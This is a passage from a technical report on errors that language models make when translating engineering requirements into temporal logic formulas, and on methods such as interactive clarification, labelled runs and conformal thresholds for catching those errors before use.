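*SCP-NL2TL* reports that 114 instructions in NL2TL's benchmark appear more than once with conflicting formulas. Any translation of one of these instructions will disagree with at least one of its reference formulas. If the instructions are spread through all 28,000 pairs, they guarantee errors on at least 0.4% of the pairs. That could be a noticeable part of T5's 2% error rate, but it is a negligible part of GPT-5.2's 48%.

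The robot-arm formula in STL-Bench contains a worse mistake. As described earlier, it allows 5 millimetres each way instead of a radius of 5 centimetres. Ye and colleagues give the correct condition for the horizontal distance from the target, in metres:

√((x − 1.8)² + (y − 0.2)²) ≤ 0.05

The reference formula instead describes a square with sides of 1 centimetre, about one seventy-ninth of the circle's area. An arm 2 centimetres from the target satisfies the requirement but violates the reference formula. Correcting the conversion would not be enough, because the square would then extend 5 centimetres each way and its corners, 7.1 centimetres from the target, would lie outside the circle. A model that writes the correct formula with the square root scores 0 on this item.

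Units of time can also be inconsistent. In the RESTL paper by Fang and colleagues, one requirement is that a brake activate "within 2 seconds", and another is that a temperature stay above 22 °C for the first 2 hours. The reference formulas for both use the interval [0,2]. Each is fine if the engineer knows which unit applies, but a program that counts seconds would check the temperature for only two seconds. The fine-tuned model in the paper's comparison wrote the temperature interval in minutes, as [0,120]. Its formula had other faults, but even a perfect formula in minutes would lose points for each number that differs from the reference.

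Andresel and colleagues found a requirement in an LTL test set that nobody could translate. It includes the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", and even the reference formula didn't help them work out what the requirement's author meant. They kept it in their results and counted it as an error for every version of their system. They also note that a translation counts as correct only if it matches the meaning the expert intended, so another plausible reading of an ambiguous sentence counts as wrong.

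These examples don't give an error rate for any of the datasets. Trained annotators checked every pair in STL-DivEn, which should have removed many errors, but the capture-the-flag experiments showed that people miss many when they judge formulas. For STL-Bench, Ye and colleagues suggest recording several acceptable formulas for each requirement and using a comparison that recognises equivalent ones. That would help with the square-root formula only if someone had first noticed that the recorded formula was wrong.

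## What mistakes do language models make, and what does each do to a system?

A formula that is too weak accepts some runs that the requirement forbids, so a monitoring program passes faulty behaviour and a planner may produce it. A formula that is too strong rejects some runs that the requirement allows, so the monitor raises false alarms and the planner may find no plan. Some formulas make both errors, on different runs.

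The same mistake can weaken or strengthen a rule, depending on which side of the arrow it is on. The rule G(p > 8 → F[0,2] open) fails only when the pressure is above 8 bar and the valve doesn't open in time. A mistake that makes the part after the arrow easier to satisfy therefore weakens the rule, while one that makes the condition before the arrow easier to satisfy strengthens it, because the rule then applies more often.

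| Mistake | After the arrow | In the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| F in place of G | too weak | too strong |
| A missing condition, where "and" should have joined it to another | too weak | too strong |
| rise(p) in place of p | too strong | too weak |
| A threshold that is too hard to reach | too strong | too weak |

A formula without an arrow behaves like the middle column, and a "not" in front of the faulty part reverses the direction.

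### Wrong operators

In RESTL's example with z₁ and z₂, the requirement is that z₂ "remains" below 0.3, and the fine-tuned model in Fang and colleagues wrote F in place of G after the arrow:

- Right: G[10,150]((z₁ < 0.2) → G[1,3](z₂ < 0.3))
- Wrong: G[10,150]((z₁ < 0.2) → F[1,3](z₂ < 0.3))

Suppose z₁ is 0.5 except at time 50, when it dips to 0.1, and z₂ is 0.25 from time 51 to 52 and 0.6 otherwise. The run violates the right formula, with robustness −0.1, because z₂ is too high between 52 and 53. It satisfies the wrong formula, with robustness +0.05, because that formula requires z₂ to be low at only one instant. A monitor using the wrong formula would therefore show no sign of a problem.

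The same model also made the opposite mistake. A temperature must stay above 22 °C for the first two hours and then rise above 30 °C at some time between hours 2 and 4. In minutes, the two formulas are:

- Right: G[0,120](T > 22) ∧ F[120,240](T > 30)
- Wrong: G[0,120](T > 22) ∧ F[0,240](T > 30) ∧ G[120,240](T > 30)

If the temperature is 25 °C for two and a half hours, reaches 31 °C for ten minutes and then settles at 28 °C, the run meets the requirement but violates the incorrect formula. Fang and colleagues classify this example as redundancy. The middle part is redundant, but deleting it would not correct the formula, because the final part still requires two full hours above 30 °C. A heating controller that followed this formula would waste a lot of energy.

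Models also mistranslate "until". In LTL, *NeuroNL2LTL* most often confused it with "weak until", which does not require the second condition ever to occur. For example, a lift door may be required to stay locked until the lift arrives. If the door stays locked but the lift never arrives, the run satisfies "weak until" but violates "until".

### Events in place of states

For the STL-Bench requirement about a stable voltage before the current surges past 75 amperes, the reference formula uses current > 75 as the trigger, and GPT-5.4 wrote rise(current > 75). To compare them on a run, let "stable" mean a voltage between 220 and 240, and let the rule look back ten seconds:

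- Reference: G(current > 75 → historically[0,10] stable)
- GPT-5.4's trigger: G(rise(current > 75) → historically[0,10] stable)

Suppose the current jumps from 60 to 80 amperes at second 20 and stays there until second 60, while the voltage is stable until second 40 and then swings widely. The reference rule applies throughout the 40 seconds of high current, so the run violates it soon after second 40. The other rule applies only at second 20, when the voltage has been stable, so the run satisfies it.

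Ye and colleagues point out that rise is a stronger condition than exceeding the threshold. Using the stronger condition as the trigger makes the whole rule weaker. Their definition of rise compares each sample with the one before it. If a recording begins with the current already at 80 amperes, there is no earlier sample, and the rule may never apply unless the program counts the start as a crossing, as FRET does.

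If the engineer used "surges past" for the moment of crossing, GPT-5.4's trigger is right and the reference would raise the false alarm.

### Wrong scope

ReasonSTL's formula for the antenna requirement has the right signals, numbers and operators, but one bracket is in the wrong place. The requirement is that the pitch stays below 1.2 degrees throughout a 120-second manoeuvre and, whenever it exceeds 0.8 degrees, drops below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds.

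- Right: G[0,120]((pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5)))
- Wrong: G[0,120](pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5))

Suppose the pitch is 0.4 degrees at the start, jumps to 1.0 at second 60 and stays there.

The right formula requires both parts to hold at every instant. At second 60, the pitch is under 1.2, so the first part holds. The pitch is also above 0.8, so it has to drop below 0.5 by second 75. It doesn't, so the run violates the formula. The robustness at that instant is the smaller of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 and the implication's value. The implication's value is the larger of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which is −0.2. No other instant gives a lower value, so the robustness of the whole run is −0.2.

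In the wrong formula, G covers only the 1.2-degree limit, and the run stays within that limit by 0.2. The recovery rule is outside G, so the program evaluates it only at time 0. At that time the pitch is 0.4, the trigger is false, and the rule holds with a value of 0.4. The result is the smaller of the two values, +0.2.

Any run that satisfies the right formula also satisfies the wrong one, so this error can only weaken the requirement. The mistranslated recovery rule can fail only in a manoeuvre that begins with the pitch above 0.8. Every other manoeuvre satisfies it whether or not the antenna recovers, so a falsification search could use up its budget without testing recovery.

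Other scope errors shift a time window. Fushimi and colleagues gave ChatGPT a command to reach B within 10 seconds and then C within 15 more "while avoiding A". If the avoidance applies to the trip from B to C, the first formula below is right. ChatGPT returned the second:

- Right: F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A)
- Wrong: F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15](C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A))

In the wrong formula, the 15 seconds of avoidance begin when the robot reaches C, after the trip is over. Two runs show the effect:

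| Run | Right formula | ChatGPT's formula |
|---|---|---|
| B at second 5, through A at 10, stays in C from 15 | violated | satisfied |
| B at second 5, touches C at 15, enters A at 28 | satisfied | violated |

The formula is therefore both too weak and too strong. A planner following it could send the robot through A and then keep it out of A after it arrived. The sentence could also mean that the robot must avoid A for the whole task, the first 25 seconds, but that reading would give the same verdicts as the right formula on both runs, so the ambiguity doesn't excuse the error.

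ChatGPT returned 14 formulas for five ambiguous commands, and 3 of them matched none of the readings that Fushimi and colleagues had identified. All three applied the avoidance requirement to the wrong time window. Fushimi and colleagues caution that a different prompt might have changed the results.

### Missing conditions

In RESTL's rear-brake example, the fine-tuned model dropped the condition that the car is in reverse gear:

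- Right: G[0,T]((obstacle ∧ reverse = 1) → F[0,2](brake = 1))
- Wrong: G[0,T](obstacle → F[0,2](brake = 1))

Suppose the car is driving forward when another car comes up behind it, the radar detects that car, and the brake stays off. The run satisfies the right formula, because the car isn't in reverse, and violates the wrong one. As a monitor, the wrong formula would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. As a specification for a controller, it would make the car brake because someone was driving close behind. That could cause a collision, so a formula that is too strong isn't necessarily safe.

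If a translation leaves out a required condition after the arrow, the formula accepts behavior that the requirement forbids. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* includes a requirement that only the user who started a call can talk and the others can only listen. Many of the formulas covered only the speaker or only the listeners. A formula that covers only the speaker would accept a call in which everyone talks. Across six models, only 27% of the translations of this short sentence were correct.

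The result was even worse, at 17%, for a requirement that permits manual override except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. In GPT-5 mini's formula, if an automatic control mode is selected and neither condition is active, then manual override is permitted at the next step. If EMCON is active, the trigger is false, so the formula holds whether or not the system permits the override. The formula therefore omits the prohibition, which would need its own rule, such as G((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬permitted). This is the same "when" and "only when" problem, even though "except" makes the intention fairly clear here.

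### Wrong numbers and units

*SCP-NL2TL* gives an example in SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations to time operators like those of STL. Some time between 12 and 17, two objects must begin to overlap and go on overlapping for ten time units. A fine-tuned LLaMA model got the inner window wrong:

- Right: F[12,17] G[0,10] overlap
- Wrong: F[12,17] G[20,30] overlap

The model seems to have written the inner window in clock time, but the window is measured from the instant that F selects. The wrong formula therefore requires an overlap that begins between times 32 and 37. A run in which the objects overlap only from 12 to 25 satisfies the right formula but violates the wrong one, and a run in which they overlap only from 32 to 47 does the opposite.

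The effect of a unit error depends on whether the number is an upper or a lower limit. Suppose the altitude signal is in metres and a model leaves 10,000 feet unconverted. If the aircraft must climb above 10,000 feet, the formula altitude > 10000 requires more than three times the correct height. An aircraft at 4,000 metres would fail, and a planner for a light aircraft would find no solution. If the aircraft must stay below 10,000 feet, altitude < 10000 would accept a flight at 9,000 metres.

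A wrong duration can also make a requirement too strict or too loose. If a model writes 15 minutes as 15 seconds, a deadline becomes impossibly tight, while a robot that must stand still for 15 minutes is allowed to drive off after 15 seconds.

### Wrong signal names

When a model writes a signal name that the trace doesn't contain, such as `rotational_speed` for `rpm`, the mistake does little harm, because the monitoring program stops with an error and someone corrects the name. Using the name of another signal in the trace is much worse, because the program runs and can return the wrong result. In the satellite with four angular velocity signals, the real value might be 1.6 degrees per second while the estimated value is 1.4. If the limit is 1.5, the run violates the formula that uses the real value but satisfies the same formula with the estimate.

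Models also create separate propositions for a condition and its negation. In *Automatic Translation*, some outputs had one proposition for "connection successful" and another for "connection unsuccessful", instead of negating the first. A solver treats the two as independent, so it will accept a situation in which the connection has both succeeded and failed.

### How common is each kind?

For RESTL, Fang and colleagues counted four types of error in samples of 100 formulas.

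| System | Predicates | Operators | Values | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B | 19 | 39 | 27 | 22 |
| KGST | 15 | 27 | 25 | 26 |
| RESTL | 6 | 15 | 18 | 14 |

Reinforcement learning reduced predicate and operator errors by more than 60% but value errors by only a third, leaving value errors as the most common type. The samples are too small for fine comparisons. A count of 15 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 23%, so the order of RESTL's error types could easily be due to chance. The drop from 39 to 15 operator errors is too large to be easily explained by chance. The fine-tuned model's errors total 107 because one formula can contain several.

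GPT-5.4 had a different profile on STL-Bench. Ye and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers, after setting aside those where the reference was at fault:

| Error | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added event operators (rise or fall) | 30 | 40.0% |
| Numerical or unit error | 26 | 34.7% |
| Signal-name problem | 26 | 34.7% |

These categories also overlap, since their counts add up to 82. The counts overstate the harm, because some name problems are harmless variants and some added events are reasonable readings. The 26 numerical errors are harder to excuse, and calculation tools can often prevent such errors.

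Neither table has a category for scope, so a misplaced bracket may be counted as an operator error or not counted at all. The LTL studies suggest this gap is serious. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, a manual check of 100 wrong formulas that had passed the system's automatic tests found wrong scope in 41%, a confused temporal operator in 28% and a wrong, missing or invented proposition in 17%. Ma and colleagues compared Req2LTL with two simpler methods and found that misread timing and lost nesting each made up nearly half of the simpler methods' errors.

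The mix of errors also changes with formula length. On LTL formulas with one or two conditions, *SCP-NL2TL* attributes 52.9% of GPT-5.2's errors to confused operators and 41.9% to scope. Errors in connectives such as "and" and "implies" were nearly absent from these short formulas but became more common in longer ones, reaching 25%. These LTL figures don't carry over directly to STL, where models also make errors in numbers, units and time windows.

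### Which mistakes go unnoticed?

Formulas that a program cannot parse are harmless because they cannot be run. In *Automatic Translation*, reviewers recorded 137 errors in the 450 formulas, and only 2 were syntax errors. The most common error was missing content, with 32 cases.

*NeuroNL2LTL* gives a fuller breakdown of its own wrong formulas. A parser rejected 8.7% of them, 12.3% were contradictions that no run could satisfy, and 7.4% were true of every run. The remaining 71.6% passed all three checks. That share may be higher, because the paper also states that 86.2% of all outputs passed. If so, the checks caught only about a fifth of the errors.

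Among the ordinary-looking formulas, those that are too strong are more likely to be discovered, because sooner or later a good run fails and an engineer looks into it. The error in the reverse-gear formula would show up on the first drive in traffic. Formulas that are too weak just produce more passes. These include the antenna formula, the F in "remains", the missing prohibition on manual override, and many errors in a trigger's threshold. Dokhanchi and colleagues note that some faults of this sort show up only when the formula is considered together with the system, as with the relief-valve rule whose pressure signal was in megapascals.

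*Automatic Translation* gives a rough indication of whether errors more often make a formula too weak or too strong. It records 23 errors that let a formula be true when the requirement was violated, and 7 that added an implication the requirement didn't contain. Most of its other error categories, such as missing content, could have either effect.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time can also miss these errors. *SCP-NL2TL* had GPT-5.2 translate each STL sentence five times. When the five formulas disagreed, the answer was wrong in 77.8% of cases, so disagreement is a useful warning. But when all five agreed, the answer was still wrong in 37.5% of cases by the dataset's references. Some of those were differences of convention, like the misplaced "always" discussed earlier, and in the rest the model repeated the same mistake in all five translations.

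A formula that is too strong can also go unnoticed if a planner satisfies it. With the faulty temperature formula, the solver would report success, the room would stay above 30 °C for two hours, and the only sign of the error would be a higher heating bill.

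## How can a wrong formula be caught before it is used?

Most wrong formulas are well formed and look ordinary, so a program can't detect the error from the formula alone. It has to compare the formula with something else, such as a user's answers, example runs, the design of the system or a second translation.

### Correcting one phrase at a time

The experiments described earlier showed that people do badly when they have to approve a whole formula. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a tool for LTL, gives them smaller pieces to check. A language model writes the formula along with a list of "sub-translations", each of which pairs a phrase from the sentence with a fragment of the formula. The user can edit, add or delete these pairs, and the model then writes the formula again with the corrected pairs in its prompt.

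For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model wrote G(a ∧ b), which requires both conditions to hold all the time. When the user changed the fragment for "b holds as well" to "→ b", the model returned G(a → b). These pairs of phrases and formula fragments can also expose an ambiguity. In another sentence, b had to hold "in the next two steps" whenever a held. The model required b exactly two steps later, but the expert who wrote the sentence meant either immediately or one step later.

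Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for such a system. Codex, a language model from 2022, translated 16 of them correctly at the first attempt, and up to three rounds of edits per sentence raised the total to 31. However, Cosler and colleagues made the edits themselves and could compare the results with the experts' formulas. This shows that editing the pieces can repair a formula, but not that an ordinary user would notice the error. One of the five sentences they could not repair was the garbled requirement ("if is exceeds") that Andresel and colleagues also failed on.

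### Asking about what the sentence leaves open

Another approach is to ask the user questions before translating. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one detector for missing information and another for ambiguity. When a detector finds a problem, a language model writes a question, the user answers it, and the model rewrites the requirement. This repeats until the detectors find no more problems. Human evaluators judged that the system clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

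A clear requirement can still get a wrong formula, as their main example shows. If a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, another signal x₂ must decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user says when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The system asked two good questions, but the formula it wrote in the last step doesn't reflect either answer. The interval [0,30] is outside the F, so it starts at time 0. Suppose x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, while x₂ is 0.3 for the first 30 seconds and 0.9 from then on. The formula is true, although x₂ never decreases after the trigger. The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, rather than to decrease by 0.5.

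DialogueSTL adds demonstrations to the questions. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, built it for a simulated robot that moves around a grid. It handles the command "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube" like this:

1. It splits the command into phrases and matches each with a condition, here "lamp on" and "cube held".
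2. It combines the conditions with F and "and", which gives nine candidate formulas with blank time limits.
3. It asks whether the tasks must happen in that order. The user says yes, which removes six candidates.
4. It asks for details that the command leaves out, such as the time limits.
5. It tests the remaining candidates on a demonstration, a run in which the user shows the robot doing the task.

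Without their time limits, the last three candidates are:

- lamp on ∧ cube held
- lamp on ∧ F(cube held)
- F(lamp on ∧ F(cube held))

The lamp is off when the demonstration starts, so the first two are false at time 0. That leaves F[0,15](lamp on ∧ F[0,10](cube held)).

The system also cuts the demonstration short to create runs that the formula should reject. If turning on the lamp had been enough, the user would have stopped there, so the system treats the run up to that point as a failure. This helps eliminate formulas that are too weak.

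DialogueSTL found exactly the right formula in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the command. It needed one or two demonstrations and asked the user between one and three questions on average. A program that always answered correctly played the user, so the figures don't include human mistakes.

One of its formulas also shows what a demonstration can miss. For a command to turn on the lamp *before* picking up the purple cube, the system most often produced F[0,10](lamp on U[0,8] cube held). Under definitions of "until" that exclude the end points, a robot that picks up the cube with the lamp off satisfies this formula, because "cube held" is true immediately. A correct demonstration will never reveal this error, so the user has to see the robot pick up the cube with the lamp off and say that this is wrong.

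### Keeping several readings

Fushimi and colleagues let the program keep several formulas until a person chooses. Their parser keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of a sentence. Fixed templates turn each analysis into a formula, and the program merges those that give the same result. Their main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". It produces two formulas:

- Avoid A only when going to C: F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
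- Avoid A in either case: F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

Suppose the robot crosses A at second 3 and reaches B at second 6, without visiting C. This path satisfies the first formula because the robot reaches B in time, but it violates the second because the robot was in A at second 3. Every path that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first, so a path can distinguish them only if it reaches B and enters A within the ten seconds. The program could draw such a path and ask the user whether it is acceptable, without requiring them to read either formula. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing users paths this way but did not test the idea with users.

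The program gives the first formula a score of 0.68 and the second 0.32. These scores come from the parser's preference for certain grammatical structures and do not depend on what A is. If A is a staircase, the engineer almost certainly means the second formula. For another command, the parser gave one of two readings a score of 0.99, so taking the highest score would nearly always discard the other.

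The list can also lack the right reading. If the robot reaches B at second 4 and enters A at second 8, the second formula rejects the path because it forbids A for the full ten seconds. If the engineer meant only that the robot must avoid A until it reaches B or C, the right formula is ¬A U[0,10] (B ∨ C). The method can't produce this formula because its template for "avoid" always uses G. The method found every reading that Fushimi and colleagues had identified in 12 sentences, but they chose the sentences themselves, and the templates cover only a few kinds of navigation task.

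### Labelling runs to eliminate candidates

A user can choose between candidate formulas by labelling runs as acceptable or unacceptable. In the first relief-valve run, where the valve is open from second 6.5 to second 20, formula B holds and A and C fail. If the engineer accepts this run, only B remains. If the engineer rejects it, A and C remain, and labelling the second run decides between them, because A holds there and C fails. At most two labels are needed. If every label eliminated half of the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one.

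Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automated this for LTL on finite traces. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels so far. It takes one as its guess and searches for a run on which the guess and a rival formula disagree. The user labels this run, and the program discards every formula that disagrees with the label, including either the guess or the rival. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program discards the rival without asking the user.

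In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point, the program's guess requires only that a delivery eventually follows every pickup. The program shows the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies the guess but violates the correct formula. The user rejects the run, which eliminates the guess.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas. When it compared all the rivals, it found every target, even though some searches generated more than five million formulas. It needed 16.2 labels on average when runs could contain any sequence of events, and 12.5 when they had to be possible in a simulated environment. The first ten labels were for random runs.

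These tests also used a simulated user who made no mistakes, but a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the right formula. The program had to know the size of the right formula to within one symbol. Hints in ordinary language reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but when the program used a wrong hint to narrow its search, it found the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs.

If a language model supplies the candidates, the engineer can use labels only to select among them. For example, if the engineer wanted the relief valve to stay open for exactly ten seconds, the labels would lead to one of the three formulas, all of which allow it to stay open longer, or to none of them. STL would also need a search method that handles thresholds and clock times, and the physical system would have to be able to produce the run.

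### Checking a formula against the design

SynthTL tests candidate formulas against the design of the system. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) used it on specifications for a communication system inside computer chips. These specifications were up to 643 words long, and their LTL formulas had up to 490 symbols.

SynthTL uses a language model to split the text into phrases and give each a placeholder. The top-level formula might be G(A → X B), where A stands for "read transaction is in progress and HREADY is high" and X means "at the next step". The model then splits and translates A in the same way. Fixed rules join the pieces, whereas nl2spec leaves this to the model. SynthTL produced the right formula in all six experiments, while an idealised version of nl2spec failed in all six, even though it started with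 the correct smallest pieces.

The user can check the pieces of a formula without having to check the whole formula. If a text has three pieces and the model offers nine options for each, the options combine into 9³ = 729 possible formulas, but the user inspects only 27 options. In one experiment, there were about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible formulas, and the user inspected 96 pieces.

Once the user has approved the pieces, a program called a model checker tests whether every possible run of the design satisfies each resulting formula. If none of the formulas holds, SynthTL marks the pieces that may be responsible. The user still has to find out whether the formula or the design is wrong.

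A formula that passes can also be wrong. A design satisfies a weaker formula more easily, and any design satisfies a formula that is always true. SynthTL reduces this risk by discarding trivially true pieces and, if several formulas hold, keeping the most restrictive ones. But a search for a reading that the design satisfies can still select one that permits a fault in the design, as may have happened with the fourth version of the autopilot requirement. The experiments could not reveal this problem because they used the known correct formula in place of a real design.

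SynthTL has been tested only on LTL. For a car or a chemical plant, engineers often have only a simulator, which can test a formula on individual runs but not on every possible run.

### Accepting some translations automatically

The methods so far need a person's attention for every requirement. *SCP-NL2TL* presents a system that gives each translation two scores, both of which are higher when the translation looks less reliable. It accepts the translation only if the combined score is low enough.

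The first score uses back-translation. GPT-5.2 turns the formula into English, and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the original sentence, rating their agreement from 0 to 100 on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus one-hundredth of the average rating, so a higher score means less agreement. In one example the ratings were 95, 92, 100 and 95, which gives 0.045, and the system accepted the formula. In another they were 95, 70, 40 and 68, which gives 0.318, and the system withheld it. But the withheld formula, written by GPT-5.2, was a reasonable interpretation of "this scenario has to always hold", so a high score doesn't always mean the formula is wrong.

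The second score measures self-consistency. The model translates the sentence five times, and a program groups the equivalent formulas. If the largest group contains m formulas, the score is 1 − m/5. It is 0 when all five agree and 0.4 when only three do.

The system averages the self-consistency and back-translation scores, because back-translation may reveal a mistake that the model repeats in all five translations. Self-consistency alone would miss the 37.5% of unanimous STL translations that were wrong.

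On STL, the combined score reached 0.706 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong translation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one about 71% of the time. This is higher than self-consistency alone (0.655) or back-translation alone (0.634), but the combined score still ranks many wrong translations as more reliable than correct ones.

### Where to set the threshold

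To choose a threshold, the system needs a calibration set, which is a collection of translations already known to be right or wrong. It also needs a risk budget α, set by the user, which limits how often it may accept a wrong formula. Suppose the calibration set has n translations, and a given threshold would accept N wrong ones. The system chooses the highest threshold for which:

(N + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

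The calculation adds 1 to both the number of accepted errors, N, and the number of calibration items because the next translation could be another accepted error. With 200 calibration items and a budget of 0.05, N + 1 can be at most 0.05 × 201 = 10.05, so N can be at most 9. Ten errors would be exactly 5% of the calibration set, but another accepted error would make 11 of 201, which exceeds the budget.

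Tied scores can make a budget impossible to meet, because the system has to accept all translations with the same score or none of them. This happened when self-consistency was the only score used. The STL calibration set for this test had 600 items, and the feasibility limit in *SCP-NL2TL* implies that 161 wrong translations had the best possible score of 0. The smallest budget the system could meet was therefore 162/601, or 27%, so it accepted nothing at a budget of 10%.

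With the combined score, it accepted 34.7% of the STL inputs at a budget of 10%. The budget limits accepted errors as a share of *all* inputs, including those the system withholds. Out of 1,000 requirements, it would accept 347 and return 653 to a person. The budget allows up to 100 of the 347 accepted formulas to be wrong, or about 29%. This is lower than GPT-5.2's overall error rate of 48%, but far too high for formulas that nobody will review. The limit applies only on average, so a particular batch can contain more errors.

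Using the score, the system could accept 34.7% of the inputs before wrong formulas used up the 10% budget. With an error rate of 48%, a system that accepted translations at random could accept about 21%. A score that perfectly separated correct translations from wrong ones would raise this to 62%, made up of all the correct translations (52% of the inputs) and wrong ones amounting to another 10%. The actual figure is closer to random selection than to a perfect score.

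The same method works much better with a more accurate translator. For SpaTiaL, the logic with spatial relations, a fine-tuned model had an error rate of about 15%, and the system accepted 88.9% of its translations at the same budget. On average, at most about 11% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For LTL, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time, and the system accepted none of its translations at a 10% budget when it used one threshold for all difficulty levels.

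### When the inputs change

The guarantee holds only if new requirements resemble the calibration set. When *SCP-NL2TL* calibrated the system on STL sentences with at least four conditions and tested it on sentences with three, the system accepted wrong formulas for 15.1% of the inputs, exceeding the budget of 10%.

A filter can set aside unusual sentences before translation. It represents each sentence as a vector and measures the distance to the most similar sentences in a reference set. If the sentence is farther away than about 95% of normal ones, the system leaves it to a person. In the test just described, the filter made no difference because the three-condition sentences didn't look unusual. In the reverse test, where the system was calibrated on three conditions and tested on four or more, the filter reduced accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6% of the inputs.

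These changes were mild because all the sentences came from the same dataset. To get a meaningful guarantee, a company would need a calibration set of its own requirements with carefully checked formulas.

### Asking for help when the model is uncertain

ConformalNL2LTL asks for help where *SCP-NL2TL* would withhold the formula. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, translate robot commands into LTL one operator or condition at a time. At each step, the program does the following:

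1. It asks a language model for the next piece several times and calculates how often each answer occurs.
2. It keeps the answers that occur often enough, using a threshold set on calibration data.
3. If one answer remains, it adds that piece to the formula. If several remain, it asks a second model in the same way and keeps the answers that both models support.
4. If several still remain, the user chooses. If none of them is right, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

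One example command tells a robot to pick up a red box and place it in storage. At one step, three of the four usable answers name the red box, if "red package" counts as the same object, and one names a green bottle, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would choose the red box, but with 0.2 it would keep both answers and query the second model.

Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates as high as 99% with a user-help rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

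SCP-NL2TL limits how many wrong formulas get through, and it can always meet that limit by accepting nothing. ConformalNL2LTL instead guarantees a minimum share of correct translations among all commands, so it can't meet its target by refusing difficult ones. Its guarantee also requires new commands to resemble the calibration data, and it assumes the user always answers correctly. But the user may have to choose between operators for a half-finished formula, which is close to the task people often got wrong in the LTL studies. STL would add steps for thresholds and time limits, which have many more possible answers.

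### Cheap checks for every formula

Some simpler checks need no calibration set and catch particular kinds of error. The first is parsing, which finds missing brackets and, given a list of the system's signals, any signal names that aren't on it.

A unit check compares the unit of each number with that of its signal. It catches 10,000 feet compared with an altitude in metres, but only if the formula still contains the word "feet". If the model wrote `altitude > 10000`, the check has no unit to compare. A list of each signal's normal range can help catch this error. For example, a light aircraft never reaches 10,000 metres, so the number would be outside the range for its altitude.

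A satisfiability check asks whether any trace can make the formula true. Engineers should run it on the negation too, because if no trace satisfies the negation, the original formula is always true. The survey answer described earlier, F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100)), is an example. Its negation is:

G[0,30](v > 100 ∧ F[0,20](v ≤ 100))

A satisfiability check can catch a formula that no trace satisfies, such as one that requires the speed to stay above 100 for the first 30 seconds and also to be at or below 100 at some time in the first 20. It cannot detect errors in formulas that some traces satisfy and others violate, which include most wrong translations.

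The vacuity check described earlier can reveal errors other than a badly chosen threshold. The faulty antenna formula applies its recovery rule only at time 0, so on a run where the pitch later reaches 1 degree, the check would report that the trigger, a pitch above 0.8, never occurred. An engineer looking at a graph of the pitch would know that something was wrong with the formula.

The most informative check is to test the formula on runs that an engineer has already labelled as good or bad. The table shows all five checks applied to mistakes from earlier in the report.

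| Mistake | Parsing | Units | Satisfiability | Vacuity | Run that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | yes | no | no | no | none needed |
| 10,000 feet as a minimum altitude, signal in metres | no | if the number has a unit | no | no | good: a flight at 4,000 metres |
| "Implies" for "and" in the survey answer | no | no | yes | on some runs | bad: a parked car |
| Antenna recovery rule outside G | no | no | no | yes | bad: pitch stays at 1 degree from second 60 |
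| F for G in "remains below 0.3" | no | no | no | no | bad: z₂ is below 0.3 only briefly |
| Missing reverse-gear condition | no | no | no | no | good: a car close behind, no braking in forward gear |
| Estimated angular velocity instead of the real one | no | no | no | no | bad: real value 1.6, estimate 1.4, limit 1.5 |

Only the labelled runs catch the last three mistakes. Good runs are needed to reveal formulas that are too strong, and bad runs to reveal those that are too weak. Recordings of normal operation may contain hardly any bad runs, so engineers may have to create them by editing a recording or changing a simulation.

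Random runs are a poor way to catch wrong formulas. Roy and Huang tested 135 wrong formulas that their program had produced in simulated environments when it stopped its search early. Sixty random runs exposed only 3 of them, and 300 exposed only 21. The other formulas gave the wrong verdict on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, but a safety requirement may exist for just such rare cases.

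Looking for runs that would expose likely mistakes is more effective. A program can swap F and G in the formula, move a bracket or change a time limit, and then search for a run on which the original and the altered version disagree. The engineer labels that run without seeing either formula. This works only if the engineer knows what the system should do in that situation, which may mean asking the requirement's author if someone else wrote it.

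## Do the methods work on real engineering requirements?

Requirements in engineering documents are longer and more complex than the sentences in most datasets, and models translate them less accurately. The clearest evidence is for LTL, because few researchers have tested STL translation on requirements from real engineering projects.

### Spacecraft requirements

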